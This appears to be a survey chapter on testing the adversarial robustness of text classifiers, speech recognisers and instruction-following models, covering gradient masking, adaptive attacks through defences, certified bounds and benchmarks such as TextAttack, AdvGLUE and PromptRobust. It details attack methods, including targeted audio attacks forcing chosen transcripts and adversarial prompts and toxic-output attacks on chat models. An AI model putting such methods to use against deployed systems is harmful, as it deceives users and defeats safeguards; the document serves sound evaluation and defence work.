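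| The search was too weak | Add queries, restarts and other attacks, and run the attack on inputs known to have a solution |
| The gradients were useless | Look for signs of gradient masking, then use an attack that works around it |
| The perturbation set was too narrow | Allow more kinds of change and attack again |

If the test's only flaw is its choice of perturbation set, the measured robust accuracy can be correct for that set but still a poor guide to performance against real attackers, who aren't limited to it. For example, two defences that had stopped most waveform noise did little against an attack by Liao and colleagues that altered speech features.

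### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They trace the problem to three causes: operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding; randomness that changes the gradient on every run; and very long calculations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. They also list five warning signs:

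- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Żelasko and colleagues attacked Espresso, an encoder-decoder speech recognition model, with an l∞ limit of 0.01 on samples scaled from −1 to 1. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised the word error rate (WER) to 65.3%, while seven-step PGD raised it to only 22.6%. They suspected that the cause was label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of each correct token. When they retrained Espresso without it, the WER was 22.2% under the one-step attack and 58.6% under PGD. A tester who ran only PGD would have concluded that label smoothing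 made the model much more robust. But the stronger attack on each model gave a WER of 65.3% with label smoothing and 58.6% without it.

Speech denoisers have the same problem. Schwarzer and colleagues found that a denoiser's size had little effect on its robustness, and that masked gradients were the only protection in any model they tested.

Scaled-up logits hid the gradients of one image defence from Auto-PGD, and they also mislead text attacks that don't compute gradients. Suppose the logits for "positive" and "negative" differ by 2, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.88. If TextFooler deletes "riveting" and the difference halves, the probability falls to 0.73, and the attack ranks the word as important. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the difference falls from 200 to 100. Both probabilities round to exactly 1, so "riveting" appears to have no effect.

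In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) scaled up the logits of DeBERTa, a language model trained to classify film reviews. This left every answer unchanged but tripled the model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack. An attacker can counter this by dividing the logits by a single number, chosen so that the model's confidence on ordinary labelled reviews matches its accuracy. The attacker then searches for edits on this rescaled copy and tries them on the original model.

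| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Logits scaled up | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Logits scaled up, attacker rescales | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Adversarial training with DDi | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
| Adversarial training with DDi, attacker rescales | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |

The figures are accuracies under attack, and DeepWordBug attacks by editing characters. DDi is a published training method. Its developers did not intend to hide anything, but a step that rescales the gradients during training made the model almost 100% confident in every answer. Nearly all of the model's apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker rescaled the logits.

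The same trick also works with logits so small that every probability is close to 50%. Matching confidence to accuracy didn't help in this case, and accuracy under DeepWordBug was still 31.52%. Searching directly for the scale that made the attack strongest lowered it to 21.98%. Raina and colleagues recommend trying a rescaled copy in every robustness test of a text classifier.

Shrinking the gradients without destroying them does little to protect a text model. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested a defence that masks gradients in image models and found that it made text classifiers only slightly more robust. The attack used gradients only to rank words by importance. That ranking stays the same even if every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, as long as none rounds to zero.

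### Including the defence in the attack

Many defences leave the model unchanged and process the input first. If g is the processing step and f the model, the defended system is f(g(x)). Testing this system with inputs built to fool f alone measures only whether g disrupts changes that were not designed to survive it. An adaptive attack searches for an input z that makes f(g(z)) wrong.

If g is smooth, the attacker can apply the chain rule through both parts. If it isn't, Athalye and colleagues run the real g forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When g(x) is close to x, the simplest approximation is to pretend that g changes nothing, which is how Carlini and Wagner made their noise survive MP3 compression.

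When a defence changes its input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the true gradient for one sample is 0.1 and each draw adds a random error of about 1. A single draw is nearly useless, but averaging 400 draws reduces the error to about 0.05.

#### Removing inaudible sound

*Dompteur* removes the parts of a recording that people can't hear, so that an attacker can't hide noise there. It deletes every frequency component below the masking threshold, along with everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. A setting Φ raises the threshold by a chosen number of decibels, which removes more of the sound.

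The adaptive attack passes the gradient through both filters by setting it to zero wherever they delete sound. The goal was to have each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, transcribed as "send secret financial report", with no limit on the noise. For each recording, the table counts the best result from four step sizes.

| System | Successful attacks | Average SNR over short segments |
|---|---|---|
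| No filter | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

From Φ = 6 upwards, the noise was on average stronger than the speech, so the filter largely achieved its purpose of making attacks audible. The attack that hides noise below the masking threshold never succeeded against Dompteur when run without changes. But the filter also raised WER on unaltered speech, from 5.55% with only the frequency limits to 7.83% at Φ = 14.

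But the zero in the last row doesn't show that the system is robust. With no limit on the noise, a successful attack always exists, because the attacker could replace the whole recording with someone saying the target sentence, as *Dompteur* notes in its threat model. In all 50 failures at Φ = 14, the search therefore failed to find an attack that existed.

The gradient calculation may be partly responsible. It gives a deleted component a gradient of zero, so the gradient can't guide the attack to make that component loud enough to get past the filter. Step size also mattered. At Φ = 6, the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest step and 43 with the largest. The table shows the noise levels this attack needed, and a better attack might need less noise.

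#### Rebuilding speech with a vocoder

Żelasko and colleagues' vocoder defence reduces a recording to its main frequencies over time and generates a new waveform from them. They tested it on DeepSpeech with 100 recordings. For the comparison below, they had also trained DeepSpeech on noisy speech.

| Attack | WER against the true text | WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, ignoring the vocoder | 37.2% | 102.4% |
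| Targeted, through the vocoder | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| PGD at a limit of 0.01, ignoring the vocoder | 32.1% | – |
| PGD at a limit of 0.01, through the vocoder | 76.7% | – |

Including the vocoder in the gradient calculation removed almost all of its protection against wrong transcripts. The attacker's chosen sentence still rarely appeared, and Żelasko and colleagues conclude that the vocoder is a useful defence against targeted attacks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the main stage of their targeted attack ran for at most 100 iterations, compared with 5,000 for the targeted attack that Olivier and Raj used on other models. The experiment does not show whether a longer search would have produced the chosen sentences.

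#### Compressing speech with a neural codec

In March 2026, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* showed that even an adaptive attack can be too weak. A neural codec compresses speech into entries from a series of lists called codebooks. Suppose the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the second contains −2, 0 and 2, and the value to store is 7.3. The codec picks 5 from the first codebook, which leaves 2.3. It then picks 2 from the second, so it rebuilds the value as 7, as it would for 7.4. Most small changes to the input don't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

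The study placed three codecs in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 and ran three attacks, each with 100 iterations and an l∞ limit:

1. PGD ignored the codec. It attacked 1,000 recordings.
2. BPDA with EOT used the codec but treated it as changing nothing when it calculated the gradient. It averaged over eight slightly noisy copies and attacked 500 of the same recordings.
3. SoftVQ-PGD replaced each choice from a codebook with a weighted average, which gives nearby entries more weight. It attacked the same 500.

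In the example, when the value is 7.3, the third method might give 5 a weight of 88% and 10 a weight of 12%, for an average of 5.6. At 7.4 the weights become 73% and 27%, and the average rises to 6.3. The gradient therefore shows which way to push the value to make the codec pick a different entry. The attack gradually shifts more of the weight to the nearest entry. The study always scored the finished recordings with the real codec.

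The table gives Whisper's WER. MP3 and Opus are ordinary compression formats, and the last three rows are neural codecs.

| Defence | PGD, limit 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, limit 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 55.08% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% | 7.10% | 24.66% |
| DAC | 11.07% | 7.03% | 16.09% |
| Mimi | 8.94% | 7.04% | 23.15% |

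The neural codecs' excellent results here warrant caution because, against all three, an attack that knew about the codec and had five times the noise limit caused fewer errors than one that ignored the codec. The study also found that, during the search, BPDA with EOT barely changed the loss, while SoftVQ-PGD made much more progress.

At a limit of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the most errors of the three attacks. Under PGD, the defence seemed to work best with a moderate number of codebooks, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attacker's noise. SoftVQ-PGD largely removed that advantage. The study didn't tune the attack for each codec, so the true error rates could be even higher.

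On Whisper without a codec, random noise at a limit of 0.005 gave a WER of 5.51% and PGD gave 76.78%. This comparison shows that PGD was a strong attack on the bare model, but it would not have revealed that PGD and BPDA were weak against the model with a codec in front.

### Spelling correction, masking and detectors

Adaptive attacks on text are often simpler because a search that uses only the model's scores can run each candidate through the defence and the classifier together, without computing a gradient through the defence.

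Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a neural spelling corrector in front of a BERT classifier for film reviews and treated the two as one model. The attacker could swap, drop, add or mistype letters inside a word, but could not change its first or last letter, and could not edit common function words or words of fewer than four letters. One well-chosen edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector raised it back to 75%.

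| Single edit allowed | Adversarial training | Spelling corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Drop a letter | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Add a letter | 50.0% | 78.0% |

The corrector that recognises the most words isn't always the safest, because robustness also depends on how many different outputs an attacker can make it produce. A corrector that replaces every unrecognised word with "a" loses information but leaves the attacker with only one wrong output to exploit.

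These results depend heavily on the rules for edits. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) attacked word-recognition defences under similar rules, then removed the rules one at a time. The attack success rate rose sharply when the attacker could change the start of a word, and again when it could change the end. The rules came from research on which jumbled words people can read, but a spammer has no reason to follow them when a word that breaks them, such as "eautiful", is still readable.

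Another text defence hides random words from the classifier, which may also hide the attacker's edits. The system can classify several randomly masked copies and average the results. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking looked most robust with one copy and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. Averaging makes the scores steadier, so the attacker can more easily see which edits work. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from disrupting the attacker's search. A tester should therefore average over many copies during the attack, even if the deployed system uses only one.

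A detector rejects suspicious inputs instead of repairing them. For text, it might be a limit on perplexity or a classifier trained to recognise altered sentences. An adaptive attack has to change the model's answer and avoid rejection, so a text search can discard any candidate that the detector flags. The tester also has to report how many ordinary inputs the detector rejects, because a detector could block every attack by rejecting every input.

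### Testing the strength of the search

If the perturbation set is small enough, a tester can try every member instead of searching. At 1,000 versions per second, checking all 1,159,201 versions of the 20-word sentence in the earlier example would take about 19 minutes. This shows whether any version in the set fools the model on that input, and gradient masking can't affect the result.

Pruthi and colleagues tried every single-character edit their rules allowed. A six-letter word has roughly 160 possible edits under those rules, so a review with ten such words has about 1,600 altered versions. If two different words are edited, there are more than a million. For two-edit attacks, they therefore kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for the second, and they note that the scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

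Exhaustive checks can also measure how much an attack misses. If an exhaustive check finds adversarial examples for 40 of 100 short sentences and the attack finds them for only 30, the attack misses a quarter of the vulnerable sentences. That share may be larger on long texts, where Yoo and colleagues found the biggest differences between search methods.

#### Inputs known to have a solution

When there are too many possible inputs to check, the tester can build cases in which a successful attack is known to exist. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) did this after two existing attacks made the chat model Vicuna produce toxic words in at most 8% of trials, which could have meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

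The study built its test cases on GPT-2, a small language model. It put up to a million different token sequences before a piece of text such as "Barack" and recorded GPT-2's next token each time. That token is nearly always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it would probably be a closing bracket. The study chose as each target a token that appeared for about one sequence in a million, and the attack had to find a sequence that produced it.

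| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

ARCA is designed to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen text, and GBDA searches over a table of token probabilities. A million random guesses would solve such a case about 63% of the time, so both attacks did worse than random search. Their failure against Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was robust. GBDA's low score doesn't mean that it is poor at attacking classifiers, since here it had to control a model's exact output from a distance. Testers need to evaluate an attack on the task they will use it for.

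#### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant the solutions in the model instead. Their test for images has four steps:

1. Take one test image and generate random variations of it, some well within the limit and some exactly at the limit.
2. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly.
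3. Run the original attack on the new model. Every variation at the limit is an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find one.
4. Try the same number of random guesses. If they succeed as often as the attack, the test was too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues also match the size of the new logits to the old ones, so that a defence which masks gradients through extreme logits still does so in the test. The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

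A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the second, one that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail the second version, but it can pass the first by luck because the detector may rarely reject anything on the new task.

The same idea could work for text. A tester could pick a few permitted rewordings of a review at random, train a new last layer to give them a different label, and see whether the attack finds any of them. If it finds none, the tester would have good reason to distrust the robust accuracy measured with that attack. Finding some would not prove that the attack is strong enough, since natural adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones.

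### Certified bounds

Certified bounds give a lower limit on the true robust accuracy. Suppose a model is tested on 100 inputs. The best attack leaves 70 correct, and a proof shows that no permitted change can make the model answer wrongly on 50 of those 70. The true robust accuracy is then between 50% and 70%. The other 20 inputs are undecided, because the attack failed on them but the proof doesn't cover them.

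Work on those 20 can narrow the gap from either side. If a stronger attack breaks 6 and a better proof covers 9 others, the range shrinks to 59% to 64%. If the remaining 5 are short enough to check exhaustively, the tester can find the exact figure. The attack and the proof must use the same model and the same perturbation set, or the two figures won't bound the same quantity.

#### Interval bound propagation

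Interval bound propagation covers all combinations of synonyms in one calculation. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest values among the permitted substitutes in each coordinate of the embedding. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible output of every layer.

Take a toy model that represents each word by one number and calls a review positive if

2 × (first word) + (second word) − 1 > 0.

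If the first word and its synonyms lie between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second word and its synonyms lie between −0.1 and 0.2, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, so every combination has a positive score. One such calculation would cover all 9,765,625 versions of a ten-word sentence with four synonyms per word.

The bounds are often wider than necessary because the method treats each coordinate separately. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0), its only synonym has (0, 1), and the model adds the two coordinates. The sum is 1 for both words. But the intervals also allow (0, 0) and (1, 1), which match neither word, so the method reports a range from 0 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the method can fail to certify a robust input.

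Developers can train a model to keep the intervals narrow, but this lowers its accuracy. In *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), one such model classified 54.3% of unaltered questions into the right topic, compared with 74.7% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

#### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many random variations of an input and takes a majority vote. A proof shows that a permitted change to the input can shift the vote only by a limited amount.

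For words, the variations can be random masks. Suppose a review has 20 words, each masked copy leaves only two of them visible, and the attacker may replace any two words. There are 190 ways to choose the two visible words, and 153 of them avoid both replaced words. So the attack leaves 80.5% of the copies unchanged and can shift the vote by at most 19.5 percentage points. If the correct label had 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 60.5% and still wins. This holds for any replacement words, so the proof needs no list of synonyms. However, the classifier has to be accurate when only two of the 20 words are visible.

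The masking defence that looked strongest with one copy used the same kind of randomness. The certificate covers only the majority vote across copies, so it does not apply to that single-copy result. A tester has to estimate the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

For audio, the variations are recordings with added Gaussian noise, and the proof covers changes up to an l2 norm of

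R = σ · q(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the correct answer's share of the vote, and q(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Żelasko and colleagues used a σ of 0.01. With that σ, if 99% of the noisy copies gave the correct answer, q(p) would be 2.33 and R about 0.023.

That is a very small change to a recording. Ten seconds of speech with an average strength of 0.05 has a norm of 20, so the certificate covers attack noise only at an SNR of about 59 dB or higher. Olivier and Raj's rule of thumb is that people can't hear noise at an SNR of 30 to 40 dB. To guarantee anything at 59 dB, the defence has to add its own noise at an SNR of 14 dB, which listeners would easily hear. Voting also requires most copies to share one answer, but a few noisy copies of a long sentence may all have slightly different transcripts.

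Żelasko and colleagues tested the smoothed models against attacks but did not calculate certified bounds. Adding noise only at test time raised DeepSpeech's word error rate (WER) on unaltered speech from 10.9% to 20.9%. Under the targeted attack, the noise raised its WER against the attacker's text from 5.1% to 80.1%, but its WER against the true text was still 98.8%.

#### S-GBT

S-GBT, which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, limits how steep and how curved a text classifier can be. Let Mⱼ be the largest slope of an output F with respect to input coordinate j, anywhere in the permitted region, and let Tⱼₖ be the largest second derivative for coordinates j and k. If a substitution moves the input by δ, then

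|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Suppose there are two coordinates, each moves by 0.1, every slope is at most 2 and every second derivative is at most 1. The slopes contribute at most 0.4 and the second derivatives at most 0.02, so the output can change by at most 0.42.

The inequality is correct, but the second term isn't needed. If the slope is never more than 2 between the two points, the output can't change by more than 0.4. Adding the curvature term therefore makes the guarantee weaker than that of the group's earlier method, which used only the slopes. S-GBT may still produce more robust models, because it penalises both slope and curvature during training.

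Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions into ten topics. That figure is the network's accuracy under one attack, the particle swarm search, on 1,000 questions it had originally classified correctly. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and no proof guarantees it. The search also took its substitutes from HowNet, whereas the paper defines robustness over each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

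The model got only 63.3% of unaltered questions right, so it answered about 57% of all questions correctly under this attack. The same calculation gives about 49% for the earlier method, so the improvement is about 8 points, compared with the 23.4 points the paper reports.

#### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set, so a proof for a list of synonyms doesn't cover misspellings, added sentences or synonyms missing from the list. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. Their own method requires the text to keep the same number of words, so it doesn't cover deletions.

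A certificate also doesn't show that the allowed word swaps preserve the correct label. If a synonym list offers "naughty" for "playful", the model must give the same answer for both words to be certified, even in a review where the swap changes the correct label. A model can meet that requirement by ignoring the difference between the words. In the extreme case, no attack can lower the accuracy of a classifier that calls every review positive, so it has a certified bound of 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

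## Test sets and toolkits for language and speech models

Published robustness evaluations take three main forms:

- A fixed test set is a file of altered inputs that researchers made once, usually by attacking older models. Every new model gets the same inputs.
- A toolkit is software that runs a new search against the model under test.
- A noise benchmark applies preset disturbances, such as typing errors or street noise, without looking for the one that does the most damage.

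Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews correctly. Random typing errors make it fail on 4 of them, examples made earlier against another model make it fail on 15, and a new search within the same limits makes it fail on 55. The model's robust accuracy on these reviews is at most 45%, but a tester would report 96% using only the typing errors, or 85% using only the earlier examples.

Examples found by attacking one model understate another model's worst case because the attack stops once it has fooled the first model. If replacing "dull" with "slow" lowers model A's score for the correct label to 0.4, the attack saves that text. The same swap may lower model B's score only to 0.7, while replacing "dull" with "dry", which nobody has tried on model B, would have lowered it to 0.3. However, people need to check the examples in a fixed set only once, and the set works on models that allow few queries.

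### Toolkits for text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, introduced a Python package that builds every attack from four interchangeable components. One of their sample commands assembles this attack on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews:

| Component | Choice |
|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label counts as a success |
| Transformation | Replace a word with one of its neighbours in an embedding space |
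| Constraints | Change at most two words, none of them twice and no common function words; the new word must have the same part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Search method | Beam search that keeps the best four texts |

In the review "Perfect performance by the actor", for example, the constraints protect "by" and "the", which leaves three words that can be replaced. If the transformation offers 15 neighbours for each, there are 45 candidates, and the constraints might reject 25 of them. The goal function checks whether any of the other 20 changes the label. If none does, the search keeps the four with the lowest scores for "positive" and changes a second word in each. The search then stops, because the constraints allow only two changes. TextFooler needed to change only one word in this review. When it replaced "perfect" with "spotless", a BERT classifier went from 99% confidence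 in "positive" to 100% in "negative".

A tester can replace one component of an attack and keep the rest. For instance, a new goal function turns TextFooler into an attack on translation models. For an ensemble, a tester should vary the search method, so that beam, genetic and swarm searches all explore the same perturbation set.

TextAttack also has 16 ready-made recipes that reproduce published attacks, but their constraints differ. The BERT-Attack recipe can change 40% of the words and requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2. The recipe for BAE, another attack that uses a masked language model, requires about 0.94. The particle swarm recipe's only constraint is to leave function words unchanged. A tester who wants a union therefore has to give all the recipes the same limits. The attack command runs one recipe at a time, so the tester also has to combine the results afterwards.

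The choice of attack recipe can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network that classified 77.30% of unaltered film reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.57% under the HotFlip recipe, 23.46% under DeepWordBug and 2.23% under TextFooler. Part of the difference comes from the HotFlip recipe's limit on the number of changed words, which the TextFooler recipe doesn't have.

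Different implementations of the same attack may also perform differently. On long film reviews, the genetic attack had a 97.0% success rate against a recurrent network in its original paper, while TextAttack's version reached 73.0%, mainly because it applies stricter language constraints. TextAttack's version of BAE had a higher success rate than the original, 88.8% compared with 73.2%, because TextAttack's network used different word vectors. Reports of robustness scores therefore need to include the software version and settings.

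Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) presented OpenAttack as a complement to TextAttack, with a looser design. Three of its 15 attacks rewrite whole sentences and did not fit TextAttack's four components. OpenAttack also works on Chinese text and can run several attacks in parallel. Using two processes cut the time for a particle swarm attack from 102 seconds per text to 52.

OpenAttack reports automatic measures of text quality alongside each success rate. On a BERT classifier for film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 90% of texts, with an average embedding similarity of 0.87 to the originals. An attack that generates new sentences with a neural network succeeded on 41%, but with an average similarity of only 0.26, so many of its texts had probably lost the original meaning. These measures can flag suspect texts but can't confirm that a text is valid, since none of the automatic filters that Chen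 and colleagues tested agreed consistently with human judgement.

Researchers sometimes use the two packages together. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), for example, used both in a competition to fool text classifiers. Smaller toolkits cover other tasks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) lists SeqAttack for models that find names in a text and RobustQA for question answering, both of which support only English.

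*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is partly a toolkit and partly a noise benchmark. It combines 16 of TextAttack's recipes with 80 transformations that never query the model. Twenty of these transformations suit any task, for example adding typing errors, imitating the mistakes of text-scanning software, or translating the text into another language and back. The other 60 are specific to a task, for example swapping the names in a text to test a model that finds names.

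A transformation can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without any search if its designer knows where models tend to fail. Gui and colleagues tested 95 models and systems, and BERT's accuracy fell by more than half on some tasks. But a model that passes such tests has resisted only the changes that someone thought of. People rated how natural and grammatical each type of transformation was, and their software uses the ratings to attach a confidence score to each result. A rating for a type of change doesn't guarantee that any particular text still has its original label.

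### AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021, *Adversarial GLUE*) built it from 14 sources: five word-level attacks, five ways of rewriting or adding sentences, and four sets of examples written by people or generated from their templates. One task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and another is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The other three are to judge whether one text follows from or answers another.

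They filtered the output of the word attacks and sentence rewriting as follows:

1. They attacked three models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. They kept an example only if it also fooled the two models it was not made for.
3. They dropped word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the sentence-level examples most similar to the originals.
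4. Five trained annotators labelled each remaining example. It stayed only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label.

Few examples survived filtering. On film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.38% to 8.97%. TextBugger, which introduces typing errors, gave the best results overall. Wang and colleagues state that about 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic filtering removed between 60% and 80% of the examples because they failed to transfer or changed too many words, neither of which makes an example invalid. The annotators then rejected roughly half or more of the rest, which is a better estimate of how often these attacks produce invalid examples.

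The final test set has 4,978 examples. Wang and colleagues didn't have annotators check about a third of them. They considered irrelevant additions, such as a random web address, valid by design, and they relied on earlier checks for the human-written examples. Even the checked examples don't allow a perfect score, because a single annotator matched the majority only 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task.

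| Model | Average score on GLUE | Average score on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 (large) | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT (XXlarge) | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.67 | 60.86 |

BERT classified only 33.03% of the altered film reviews correctly, worse than guessing. This is partly because Wang and colleagues chose most of the examples for having fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, although the models in the table came from different training runs. Comparisons between BERT and DeBERTa on these examples are therefore somewhat biased against BERT.

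For the same reason, an AdvGLUE score does not measure robust accuracy. Suppose that attacks on 1,000 sentences leave 40 examples after filtering, and a new model gets 24 of them right. It scores 60%, but this shows only that 16 of the 1,000 sentences have an adversarial example for this model. If the model answers all the original sentences correctly, its robust accuracy could be anything up to 98.4%. A tester would have to attack the new model directly to find out how far below that it is.

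### PromptRobust

A language model that follows instructions receives an instruction and an item to work on. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered only the instruction. One instruction can be used for thousands of reviews, so a bad edit to it can spoil every answer, much as one universal sound can stop Whisper from transcribing many recordings.

Seven attacks across 13 datasets, covering tasks from film reviews to translation and mathematics, produced 4,788 adversarial prompts. Two attacks introduce typing errors, and two, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace words. Two more add text to the end of the instruction, either a random string of ten letters and digits or a phrase such as "and true is true". The last imitates non-native speakers by translating instructions written in six other languages into English.

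The score is the relative fall in performance:

drop = 1 − (score with the altered prompt / score with the original prompt).

A loss of 20 points is a relative drop of 25% for a model that starts at 80%, but 50% for a weaker model that starts at 40%. A negative drop means that the altered prompt worked better than the original.

| Attack | Average drop |
|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 33% |
| TextFooler | 31% |
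| Translated instructions | 22% |
| TextBugger | 21% |
| DeepWordBug | 17% |
| Random string added | 12% |
| "True is true" added | 11% |

The average drop was 69% for the chat model Vicuna, 51% for the chat model Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT, and 13% and 8% for two Google models, Flan-T5 and UL2. GPT-4's average drop was also 8%, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only with the prompts they had made for ChatGPT because they considered a new search on GPT-4 too expensive. They acknowledge that its figure may be low because those prompts transferred poorly rather than because GPT-4 is robust.

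Their transfer tests suggest how large that effect can be. Prompts made for Flan-T5, UL2 or Vicuna lowered ChatGPT's performance by about 6%, 5% and 3%, averaged over the seven attacks, even though Zhu and colleagues had picked the most damaging ones. Prompts found by searching on ChatGPT itself lowered it by 18%. If GPT-4's result understates its weakness by a similar factor, GPT-4 was no more robust than ChatGPT.

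At least 85% of people surveyed found the prompts acceptable, far better than the usual result for these attacks on reviews. But prompts have a lower standard to meet, because readers can still follow a clumsy instruction, while changing a word in a review can reverse the opinion that the model has to detect.

The right score for these results is the model's performance under the single most damaging prompt, because in this threat model the attacker has to use one prompt for the whole dataset. A tester can't combine the results with a per-example union, which lets the attacker pick a different edit for each input.

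*PromptRobust* left out newer ways of prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step. *SelfPrompt* (2024), a later test, generates its own adversarial prompts about facts in a given field. On one dataset, when the original prompts came from templates, the small open model Phi-3-mini scored 0.648 for robustness and the larger Phi-3-small scored 0.695. When a language model wrote the original prompts, the scores were 0.619 and 0.694. The larger model scored higher both times, but its lead was wider with the model-written prompts.

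### The robust_speech package

For speech, the closest equivalent of TextAttack is robust_speech, the software that Olivier and Raj released with their 2022 comparison of seven models. It extends SpeechBrain, an open toolkit for building speech models, and includes the main attacks from that comparison:

| Attack | Goal | What it needs | Iterations in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ or l2 | Any wrong transcript | Gradients | 100 |
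| Carlini and Wagner | A chosen sentence | Gradients | 5,000 |
| Masked noise, after Qin and colleagues | A chosen sentence | Gradients | – |
| Attack on the encoder's representation | Any wrong transcript | Gradients, but no transcript | 500 |
| Genetic search | Any wrong transcript | The model's scores | 2,000 |
| Kenansville | Any wrong transcript | No gradients or scores | – |

PGD and Kenansville accept a minimum SNR, so a tester can run them at several levels and plot word error rate against noise, as in the robustness curves for images. The package relies on the SNR limit alone to keep the examples valid. Nobody listened to the results, whereas Qin and colleagues had volunteers listen to theirs.

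The list covers white-box, black-box and signal-processing attacks, which is a good start for an ensemble. But the attacks are designed for different goals, and the genetic search is too weak to substitute for Square Attack. Running all of them produces separate scores, and a tester has to choose one definition of failure before combining them. The 2022 comparison also did not include transducers, a type of model common in live transcription.

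### Speech Robust Bench

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, put noise and attacks into one evaluation with 114 kinds and levels of disturbance. Most of them are ordinary conditions, applied to audiobooks and TED talks at four levels of severity:

| Disturbance | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise, music or other voices | 30 dB | 0 dB |
| Simulated room echo, time to fade | 0.27 seconds | 1.33 seconds |
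| Faster speech | 1.25 times | Twice |
| Higher or lower pitch | A quarter of an octave | One octave |
| PGD on each recording | 40 dB | 10 dB |
| One universal perturbation | 40 dB | 10 dB |

The noise levels in the table come from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives a range of 40 to 10 dB for environmental noise. The benchmark also includes real recordings of accents, meetings and dinner parties, as well as computer-generated speech.

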